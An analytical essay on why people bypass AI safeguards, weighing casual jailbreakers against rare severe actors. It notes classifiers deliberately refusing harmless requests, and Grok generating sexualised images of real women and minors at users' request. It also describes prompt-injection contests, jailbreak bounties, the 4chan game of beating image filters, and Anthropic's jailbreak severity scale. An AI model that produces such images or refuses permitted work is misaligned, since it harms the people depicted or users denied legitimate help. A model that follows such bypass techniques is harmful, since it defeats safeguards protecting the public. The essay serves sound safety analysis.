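The largest open contest of 2026 began in October on the Arena, a website run by the security company Gray Swan. According to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), it offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post for an AI agent to read and obey. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Gray Swan had already held six rounds on the subject since late 2025.

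*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants in an earlier Gray Swan competition submitted 67,634 attacks on 13 models. About one in eight attacks succeeded (8,648). The American standards agency NIST, whose AI centre helped analyse the data, values such contests because they test defences against people who are really trying to break them.

These contests differ from what casual users do at home. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun wants a reply for themselves, whereas an indirect injection hijacks an agent working for somebody else and takes more skill to set up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now both able and willing to test the leading models. When the Arena opened in September 2024, clever players could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the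 top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. The site's community reached about 15,000 people, and Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking now if the company hadn't worked to keep it going.

The new Arena has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate with no technical background could still become competent fairly quickly. He has an interest in saying so because he needs new players, but the example of the Melbourne lawyer supports his claim.

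Some other programmes are much less open. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement partly protects OpenAI against testers who would rather publish, but the application process will probably deter most people who only want to play.

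Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for security researchers who find ways to get hacking help out of Claude Fable 5, and has drafted a severity scale for such jailbreaks. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. A trick that gets a model to find a famous old flaw that every scanner already detects would score zero on the first measure. Tricks that reveal Claude's general instructions are out of scope because Anthropic publishes those instructions.

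A major developer thus accepts that some jailbreaks do no harm worth measuring, as people who call the behaviour exploration have argued. But this raises a problem for their other claim, that casual users provide useful testing, because a developer may not learn much from a jailbreak that is too harmless to worry about.

Ordinary people can still find weaknesses that specialists miss, for example in how a model handles different languages. The government agency IMDA (2026) reported that in Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge, getting a secret phrase out of a model in English took 58 techniques and a little over an hour. In Khmer, one simple question worked immediately. A Khmer speaker with no interest in security could have found this weakness by accident.

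### Refusing less

If people mostly attempt bypasses after a refusal, as Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests, a chatbot that refuses fewer harmless requests should give them less reason to try. This would apply even if nobody improved the filters.

Developers knowingly accept some unnecessary refusals for the sake of caution. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin applies to hacking, which few casual users ask about. But it frustrates those who do, such as a student who wants to understand a network scan, and this kind of frustration leads people to rephrase their requests. Contests can help find bad refusals as well as weak safeguards. In an earlier challenge, Gray Swan gave some of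 its prizes to players who flagged requests that a model should not have refused.

Grosse and Ebert suggest that for some kinds of bypassing, developers could loosen the limits and tell users about it, as with an "experimental mode". They leave the design to researchers who study how people use computers. In one plausible version, users would turn the mode on themselves and read a warning that replies may be crude or disturbing, while hard rules on matters such as weapons would still apply. The novelist in their survey who had trouble with a gory scene could then have written it without bypassing the limits.

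The mode would do less for people who enjoy the contest, such as players of Willison's game, because switching off a refusal in the settings is no challenge. Public games like Gandalf suit them better because they offer a system to beat and permission to attack it. But no study appears to have checked whether people who play these games leave ordinary chatbots alone afterwards, and some may just get better at bypassing them.

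OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would have been the largest trial of looser rules. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults could get erotica from ChatGPT starting that December. He told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI later moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026 (Engadget, 2026, *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*). In March 2026 OpenAI postponed it again without giving a new date.

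Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reproduces a statement that an OpenAI spokesperson gave to the news site Axios. The spokesperson said that other work mattered more to more users, and that OpenAI stood by the idea of "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to do the mode well. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in early September there was still no launch date and the old restrictions applied. OpenAI had delayed adult mode without abandoning it, and its stated reasons were unrelated to whether looser rules would reduce bypassing.

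A looser mode may also attract people it was not meant for. For adult mode, these would mainly be teenagers. Since January 2026, OpenAI has been introducing software that estimates users' ages and adds protections for those it classifies as minors. Teenagers who used to look for wording that got past the filter might now try to pass as adults instead. The software will also misclassify some adults as minors, and they will be as annoyed as before.

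Malicious actors could also switch on an experimental mode, so the safest course is to loosen only the restrictions on content that would be fairly harmless whoever requested it, such as swearing, insults and fictional violence. That would satisfy many writers and role-players, but not people who want answers about drugs or explosives, whatever their reasons for asking.

Nobody seems to have measured whether looser rules reduce bypassing. If OpenAI launches adult mode, it could count how often verified adults try to get round refusals before and after. Attempts to get sexual content would fall almost automatically, because it would no longer be forbidden. Attempts to get other forbidden content would be more informative. If those rose, some users had probably wanted a rule to break and moved on to another one.

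## The view that casual users are a threat because of their number

The argument from number starts with the person harmed, while people who regard casual bypassing as exploration look mainly at what the user wanted. A woman whose classmate makes a sexual image of her is harmed just as much if the classmate did it out of boredom.

In its simplest form, the argument is a multiplication. If N people try to get a forbidden output, a share p of them succeed, and each success does an amount of harm h, the total harm is

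N × p × h

If a million people try to get a harmful output and a safeguard stops 99% of them, the result is still 10,000 harmful outputs. In this calculation, motive matters only because it affects how much harm each output does. Someone who posts a picture does more damage than someone who deletes it. The calculation also assumes that a single output is enough to hurt somebody and that using it takes no skill. A sexual image of a real person meets both conditions, because the user only has to post it.

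Sometimes a single success leads to most of the harm, because other people copy the result. The risk then depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If there are N independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, 3,000 attempts make at least one success about 95% likely. People who tell one another what worked will probably need fewer attempts.

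### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One of them stayed up for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views, according to Bloomberg News' *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. X blocked all searches for her name for several days.

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to the anonymous message board 4chan. A thread there encouraged people to bypass the filters of image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft Designer, and to share what worked. The instructions included the line "Good luck, be creative." For weeks, users had held daily competitions to make sexual images of famous women. Successful players received compliments, and one player complained of getting a picture in a swimsuit instead of a nude. Graphika dated the first sexual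 AI image of Swift in the thread to 6 January, 11 days before such images reportedly reached the messaging app Telegram and 12 days before they reached X (The New York Times, *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says*, 2024).

These dates make 4chan the likely origin, and the news reports say "probably" or "likely". The same images also appeared in a Telegram group a day before they flooded X, according to the news site 404 Media, which Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes. That group used at least one free Microsoft tool. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that OpenAI denied the images came from ChatGPT or its programming interface, while Microsoft was still investigating. The public evidence does not establish which generator produced the viral images or how many people took part in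 the game. The people who made the images may also not be the people who spread them.

Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said the 4chan community saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". Winning there produced a degrading picture of a real woman, whereas the list of crimes in Willison's game hardly mattered once the player had won.

The 4chan players may not have been casual users. They played for the challenge and the compliments, but anyone who sets out to make a nude picture of a woman without her consent already plans to wrong her. López G. called the activity malicious, and a strict reading of "no harmful plan" would exclude these players. Supporters of the argument from number can accept this, since their point is that people will do serious harm for fun. But the case provides little evidence about the much larger group who want a chatbot to swear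 or finish a story.

Users of the same boards later changed their methods. *Abusing Athletes* (López G.) describes how 4chan users targeted five women who competed in the 2026 Winter Olympics. By then the users were running unmoderated models on their own computers, partly because the mainstream generators had become stricter. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found the same on a larger scale. The researchers collected 41 days of posts from one 4chan board in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos, mostly with automated detectors. Models that anyone can download dominated, and the researchers saw only a few cases of people jailbreaking a restricted service.

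Most people on that board could not make the images themselves. They posted 16,876 requests, and about 23% got a matching response. A fifth of all the material came from 61 providers who used a name, but most posts were anonymous, so the true number of providers is unknown. Stricter mainstream filters thus seem to have made skill necessary again, at least on this board. But 17 of the 61 taught others how to make the images, and anyone with a photograph and a few cents can use a commercial "nudify" website. Three-quarters of the requests were for images of people who were not famous, and some providers asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which makes it hard to describe the activity as a game against a filter.

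### Grok, where there was little to bypass

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, gained a photo-editing feature in December 2025. Users could reply to someone's picture with a request to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

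Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of these images and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and estimated a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which would mean more than 23,000 in total.

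The lower figure is safer to cite. The Center's three million included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of the images may have been fairly innocent beach pictures. Neither method could establish whether the people shown had consented. Even if both counts were several times too high, there would still be hundreds of thousands of images.

In those first days, most users did not bypass any safeguards. Plain requests were enough, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which draws on over 20,000 images and 50,000 requests, attributes the images to a lack of guardrails. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", though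 a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers knew. Some users did work on their wording. The Guardian reported on a sample of roughly 500 posts in which users coached one another, but much of that coaching was about what the picture should show.

Grok is therefore poor evidence about people who jailbreak, but better evidence of what happens when nobody needs to. The number of images rose fourteenfold in a little over a week, probably in large part because of people who would never have bothered to get around a filter. A modest safeguard can be very effective against such people even if a determined user would get past it.

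X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users on about 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website at the time. After these changes, users had a safeguard to bypass, and Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents identified substitute words that people used to evade Grok's safeguards.

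Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how much sexual imagery of real people remained after the restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected two million public conversations with Grok, about 50,000 of which contained a generated image they could examine. A model picked out likely cases, and human review of each one confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. Without the 57 in which users said the picture was of themselves, the share is 2.94%. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 41% or 65% to show how well the restrictions worked, because the definitions differ and the researchers had no data from before the restrictions.

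Their figures also show how concentrated the harm was. The cases involved 839 users, and the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56% of them. The nine most active users made a fifth of all the images. Banning every repeat requester would still have left 669 cases, each from a different person. The true concentration is probably higher, since a sample of conversations will catch many repeat users only once. A platform would need to deal with both the few heavy users and the many occasional ones, and counting users alone would understate the heavy users' share of the harm.

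Within weeks of the January images, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok. The European Commission also began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* announced a British case under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. The European and British investigations both concern the platform's duties and do not depend on whether users tricked the model.

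### The curious employee

If an employee gets the company's assistant to reveal the boss's salary, just to see whether it works, that single answer has exposed a real person's pay. A few more answers might expose the pay of a whole department.

Whether this can happen depends mostly on how the company has connected the assistant. Such a system usually searches the company's files and gives the results to the language model, which writes the answer. If the search runs with broad permissions of its own, the salary records can reach the model no matter who asks, and only an instruction to keep them secret protects them. HackAPrompt's contestants showed that such instructions offer little protection. If the search runs with the employee's permissions instead, records the employee isn't allowed to see never reach the model, so no prompt can extract them.

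Grosse and Ebert recommend the second arrangement in principle when they call for technical guardrails that enforce "need to know", so that people can see only the data their work requires. They also want company security policies to tell staff not to retrieve or share sensitive information through a chatbot. Before deployment, a company should consider the model's abilities, how people will use the assistant, and which tools it can reach. They advise special care with "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without their employer knowing.

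Grosse and Ebert base this warning on how common the necessary conditions are. Of the 601 respondents who used a chatbot at work, 142 had given it access to another program, most often office software, a calendar or email. But the survey didn't ask whether people had tried to get round refusals at work or at home, and it didn't record any leaks. Grosse and Ebert also cite findings that actual exploits are still rare. The workplace warning is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the image cases.

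The number of curious employees also matters less here than how the assistant's access rights are set. If it is connected to records without proper access rights, one employee can expose everyone's records, and others who find the same answers add little. Proper rights would limit even a thousand curious employees to what they could already open.

### When the person harmed is the user

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of them about self-harm. In August his family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn of the chatbot's dangers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

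OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death in a court filing that November. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company argued he had broken its terms of use and intentionally worked around its safety filters by disguising what he meant. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. These are both sides' claims in a lawsuit and don't establish what caused his death.

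OpenAI describes Raine giving a different reason for asking after a refusal. Novelists and curious students do this too, although Raine was not a casual user in the sense of someone playing with a chatbot. Among the very large number of people who do this, some will be in danger themselves, and they can come to harm without any skill or anyone else's involvement. Inie and colleagues' interviewees tended to take harm to the user less seriously, which is reasonable for an adult asking about tax evasion but a bad rule for a child in distress.

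In ordinary computer security, someone who gets around a protection counts as an adversary, and OpenAI's defence relies on a similar idea. But a safeguard against self-harm protects the same person who gets around it, so an attempt to bypass it may be a reason for more care. If OpenAI's count is right, its system responded to signs of danger in one teenager's conversations more than 100 times, which gave OpenAI far more evidence than it would have about most people who rephrase a question. Stricter refusals alone might not help, given how insulted some users in *Beyond the Single Turn* felt.

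### One output or many steps

Multiplying the number of users by their rate of success at getting past a safeguard overestimates harms that take a long series of correct steps. Suppose 100,000 people try to get past a safeguard and 1,000 succeed. If each output is a sexual image of a real person, there are 1,000 such images. But suppose the output is advice on a dangerous project with ten steps, and an untrained person has an even chance of getting each step right. The share who would complete all ten is 0.5 to the tenth power, so only about one of the 1,000 would finish, even if all of them made a serious attempt, and most casual users wouldn't start.

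This protection depends on the model giving only limited help. If its advice raised the chance of success at each step to 90%, about 350 of the 1,000 would finish. Real steps are not independent, and some need equipment or practice that no text can supply, so the figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is to those chances. But they show why evidence from image abuse can't settle how dangerous a crowd of amateurs would be in a field like biology. Evidence about weapons can't settle the risk of image abuse either, because a model that is excellent at refusing weapons questions may still be used to humiliate thousands of people.

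### Is a model of attackers the right tool?

Some critics of this view accept that casual users cause harm through their number but doubt that security teams should treat them as attackers. They argue that most of the harm comes from how a company has built its product, and that the law should deal with the rest.

Grok is a good example of this. Fontana and colleagues point out that making a fake sexual image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere. On X, users could do all of this with a single public reply. The danger was clear without knowing their motives. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check whether an edit sexualises a real person before the image appears, and that the check consider the whole conversation, because many of the requests look harmless on their own. Access rights similarly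 limit what a curious employee can do.

Lawmakers have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed more rules or needed to enforce its existing ones.

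Enforcement is the weak point. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new American law did not suppress activity on three forums where people make such images. They also cite a 2024 audit of X, in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly.

The reply is less convincing for the Swift images. The generators already had filters, and a group of people set out to beat them as a game. A developer who doesn't expect this will probably treat each new trick as an isolated fault, and each fix will give the group a new challenge. It helps to know that these users enjoy obstacles, share methods and will move to unfiltered models when the obstacles get too hard. The developer can do little about that move. A law against making or sharing the images still applies after it, but the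 police can enforce it only if they can identify anonymous posters.

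## The view that threat models should centre on the few who could do severe harm

Very few people want to cause mass deaths, but one who succeeded would do more damage than a great many cases of minor misuse, such as rude poems and leaked salaries. On this view, developers should build their strongest safeguards around those few people, and casual users matter only where they make such a person's work easier. Anthropic has published much of its reasoning for this approach, first about biological weapons and later about hacking.

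### Long projects and universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says they should stop people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a model's help to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

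Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. It concluded that such projects require a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently get stuck at one or more bottlenecks. A model could therefore help mostly by answering questions repeatedly over a long period. Someone who depends on that much help needs a universal jailbreak that doesn't make the answers worse. If Anthropic can keep such jailbreaks rare and close them quickly, a person with only a basic background will probably get stuck.

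For the same reason, the protections do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, as Anthropic said at the launch. A student who tricks Claude into giving that formula has broken the usage policy but hasn't defeated the ASL-3 protections as Anthropic defines them.

The would-be weapon maker in Anthropic's threat model differs from a casual user in motive and persistence, although the two may be equally skilled. Eight of the 28 enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had doctorates, so some hobbyists are better educated than the would-be weapon maker. Most hobbyists stop after an afternoon, while the ASL-3 standard requires protections to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a model.

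Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarises a trial that gives some support to the claim that these projects tend to fail. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the internet but not Claude scored 25% under Deloitte's marking scheme. Those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, but every participant still ran into critical failures. This fits the idea that a project can fail even when a model helps a great deal, though a two-day exercise on paper can't show what would happen over months in a laboratory.

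Outsiders can't check the rest of the threat model, because Anthropic keeps the details secret to avoid encouraging attempts. In a footnote to the ASL-3 report, Anthropic says it didn't know for certain how long someone would need access before the model helped much, how many potential actors there were, or how the difficulty of making a weapon might change. Uncertainty about the number of actors is a problem for this view, which assumes that few people could do severe harm. If there were ten times as many as Anthropic supposed, the expected harm would be about ten times as high.

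### How the threat model changed in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to do severe harm. It ranked jailbreaks by how well the model's answers held up and by how many questions in the field the method worked on. It most feared universal jailbreaks that still give detailed and accurate answers, which it had called "highly effective universal jailbreaks" the year before. Methods that work only briefly or make the model less capable ranked much lower.

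Anthropic also became more open about where the argument could fail. Someone might get a complete plan from the model in one session and then carry it out alone. Anthropic was unsure whether a non-expert could do this, but thought that a person with months to spend would gain far more from continuing help. If that is wrong, its classifiers should still block many short exchanges, though Anthropic is less confident in that protection.

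Two supporting measures had worked less well than Anthropic planned. In 2025 it had described offline monitoring, which searches stored conversations for jailbreaks, as an important backstop. By February it had made this a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". It had also expected to fix newly found jailbreaks within days to weeks, but now admitted that repairs had taken longer than it hoped. Both shortfalls made Anthropic rely more on the classifiers that run during the conversation.

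The February report also covers a second, more capable kind of actor, moderately well-resourced teams that probably include experts and might design a new pathogen instead of making a known one. Anthropic (2026) added a threshold for such teams to its safety policy in March 2025 and revised the wording in May 2026. In February it thought Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help them much. It had not extended its strongest safeguards to everything they might ask, because doing so could block a lot of useful biology.

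Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic training who want to make a known weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

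The expert in a secret weapons programme resembles a casual user even less than the science graduate did, but the safeguards against that expert affected far more people. A filter that blocks almost all biology also blocks a student revising for an exam. If refusals prompt people to try bypassing safeguards, as Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests, a policy designed to stop the few who could do severe harm may increase casual bypassing.

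### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic took both offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

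The government used an export control, apparently in response to a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At first they described it to the company only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of program files and fix any flaws.

On 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration.

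Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because the Amazon method worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unlock one dangerous behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, although government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch.

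Casual users seem to have played no part. The method came from researchers at one of the world's largest companies, and Anthropic doesn't mention Pliny the Liberator, who announced a jailbreak of the same model that month, in either of its accounts.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument for judging jailbreaks by what they make possible, but it comes from the company whose product was unavailable for almost three weeks, and officials did not give their reasons in the letter. Anthropic reports that government researchers later tested its old and new safeguards and considered both very strong.

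The settlement still treated the method as something to block, although in Anthropic's opinion the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

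### Scoring a jailbreak by what it unlocks

Anthropic says part of the trouble in June was that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0, for informational findings, to 4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on scores along four axes.

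| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Other available tools can do the same, or an expert must pick out the few answers that work |
| Breadth | The method works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try and takes little skill with language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
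| Discoverability | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which scores 0 |

Capability gain measures uplift, the help a malicious actor gets beyond what other tools and information already give. It concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting. A jailbreak could need a brilliant prompter yet produce little that a hacker wants, or be trivial to use and produce something no other tool can. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, and Anthropic's staff can set the final level higher if they think the sum understates the danger.

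Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find this flaw, the first step is to ask what the attacker gained. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding gets level 0, even if the jailbreak method is widely available online and works on the first try.

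Now suppose the same thing had happened in December 2021, and that no other tool could find the flaw then. Capability gain would be above 0, so the other axes would count. If the method found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth. Staff could still raise the level, because one of the listed reasons for doing so is a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The model does the same thing in both cases, but an attacker in 2021 would have gained far more from it.

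Under the same rules, the Amazon method would probably have scored 0 for capability gain, because so many other models matched its results. The scale would then have classed the finding as informational, even though it led to all of a product's users losing access. A government might reasonably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

None of the axes measures why someone looked for the jailbreak, so a bored student and a criminal who find the same method get the same score for it. Casual users affect the score mainly through discoverability. A method gets full marks on that axis if an enthusiast posts it on a forum, and none if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If an amateur found a method in an afternoon for fun, others can probably find it too, whereas one that took a professional team months may stay hidden.

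The scale has no axis for the number of people who would use a jailbreak, and it gives a lower score for capability gain if the output helps only novices. A method that let thousands of teenagers break into one another's accounts might not help experts, which would lower its score for capability gain, although high scores on other axes could partly make up for this. This makes sense for a scale meant to pick out the most dangerous findings, but the scale would be a poor guide to harms that come from large numbers of users.

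### Harms that the strongest safeguards don't cover

Nobody can give every forbidden request the attention that Anthropic gives to biological weapons. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, tested on just eight questions, and more than 100 people have worked on this in an average month since May 2025. An equally intense effort against swearing or gory fiction would be expensive and would annoy many writers.

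Centring threat models on the few who could do severe harm is defensible only if something else deals with the other risks. Anthropic accepts that catastrophic risks are not the only ones that matter and assigns the others to its usage policy and to separate teams. Even within computer security, the Fable 5 classifiers leave out ordinary fraud and scams, some of which other classifiers block. Sexual images of real people also need their own checks, because a company could have excellent defences against weapon makers and still release a product like Grok's photo editor.

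Anthropic's own records also suggest that much misuse happens away from the most heavily guarded models. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are less capable than the Fable and Mythos class. Strong safeguards may have driven people to these models, which would count in favour of the approach. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and malicious actors may have used the models they already had.

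### Are severe actors rare?

Attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare and have killed limited numbers of people. This could be because few people want to carry them out or because few people can. If few people want to, better models will change little. But if many want to and lack the skill, each improvement in what they can learn from a jailbroken model will make more of them dangerous.

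In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Anthropic's trial suggests a more modest effect, since all its participants' plans had critical failures, but it used a model that is now several generations old. According to WDBO, Anthropic's September report includes unnamed actors who sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, though a few detected cases don't show how many others there were.

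Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a rough calculation for well-resourced groups that might build a new pathogen. According to the AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it gives each potential actor a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful group a 5–20% chance per decade of using or accidentally releasing the pathogen. These multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that thezvi quotes are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so Anthropic seems to have assumed about ten actors.

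With a hundred actors, the top of the range would be roughly 1 in 5. thezvi thinks several of the individual figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and also asks how many actors there are. He agrees that a catastrophe is unlikely while only a few groups have the necessary resources, but thinks this would change if the threshold fell much.

### One answer at a bottleneck

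The argument for ignoring narrow jailbreaks is that a single answer helps little. thezvi doubts this because someone who lacks only one thing might get it from one conversation.

Both sides can be right about different people. In the earlier example of a ten-step project, a novice with an even chance at each step had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing. If a narrow jailbreak raises the chance at one step from 50% to 90%, the overall chance rises to a little under 2 in 1,000, and the novice will almost certainly still fail. A trained specialist who has a 95% chance at nine of the steps but only a 5% chance at the tenth has an overall chance of about 3%. If one good answer raises the chance at the tenth step to 50%, the specialist's overall chance rises to about 32%.

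So the focus on universal jailbreaks suits the science graduate of the 2025 report much better than it suits the expert teams that Anthropic now worries about. Those teams could find a hobbyist's narrow jailbreak very useful if it covered the right step and produced a correct answer. Few will meet both conditions, because casual users have no reason to target the steps that delay a weapons programme, and jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse.

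### Are universal jailbreaks hard to find?

By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined, though some took experts many hours. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one for Fable 5. The approach therefore depends on such jailbreaks being too rare and short-lived for a person who needs months of help to rely on. Whether the public can find working ones is a separate question, on which Anthropic's record up to February was good.

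Its private record is more mixed. Most of the universal jailbreaks that testers found seemed to make the model's answers worse, and many used overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also have blocked others. But the slow repairs left the model vulnerable for longer. According to thezvi, the August report also shows that AISI was much more successful at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's testing arrangements. This means that Anthropic's bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that a capable outsider would find.

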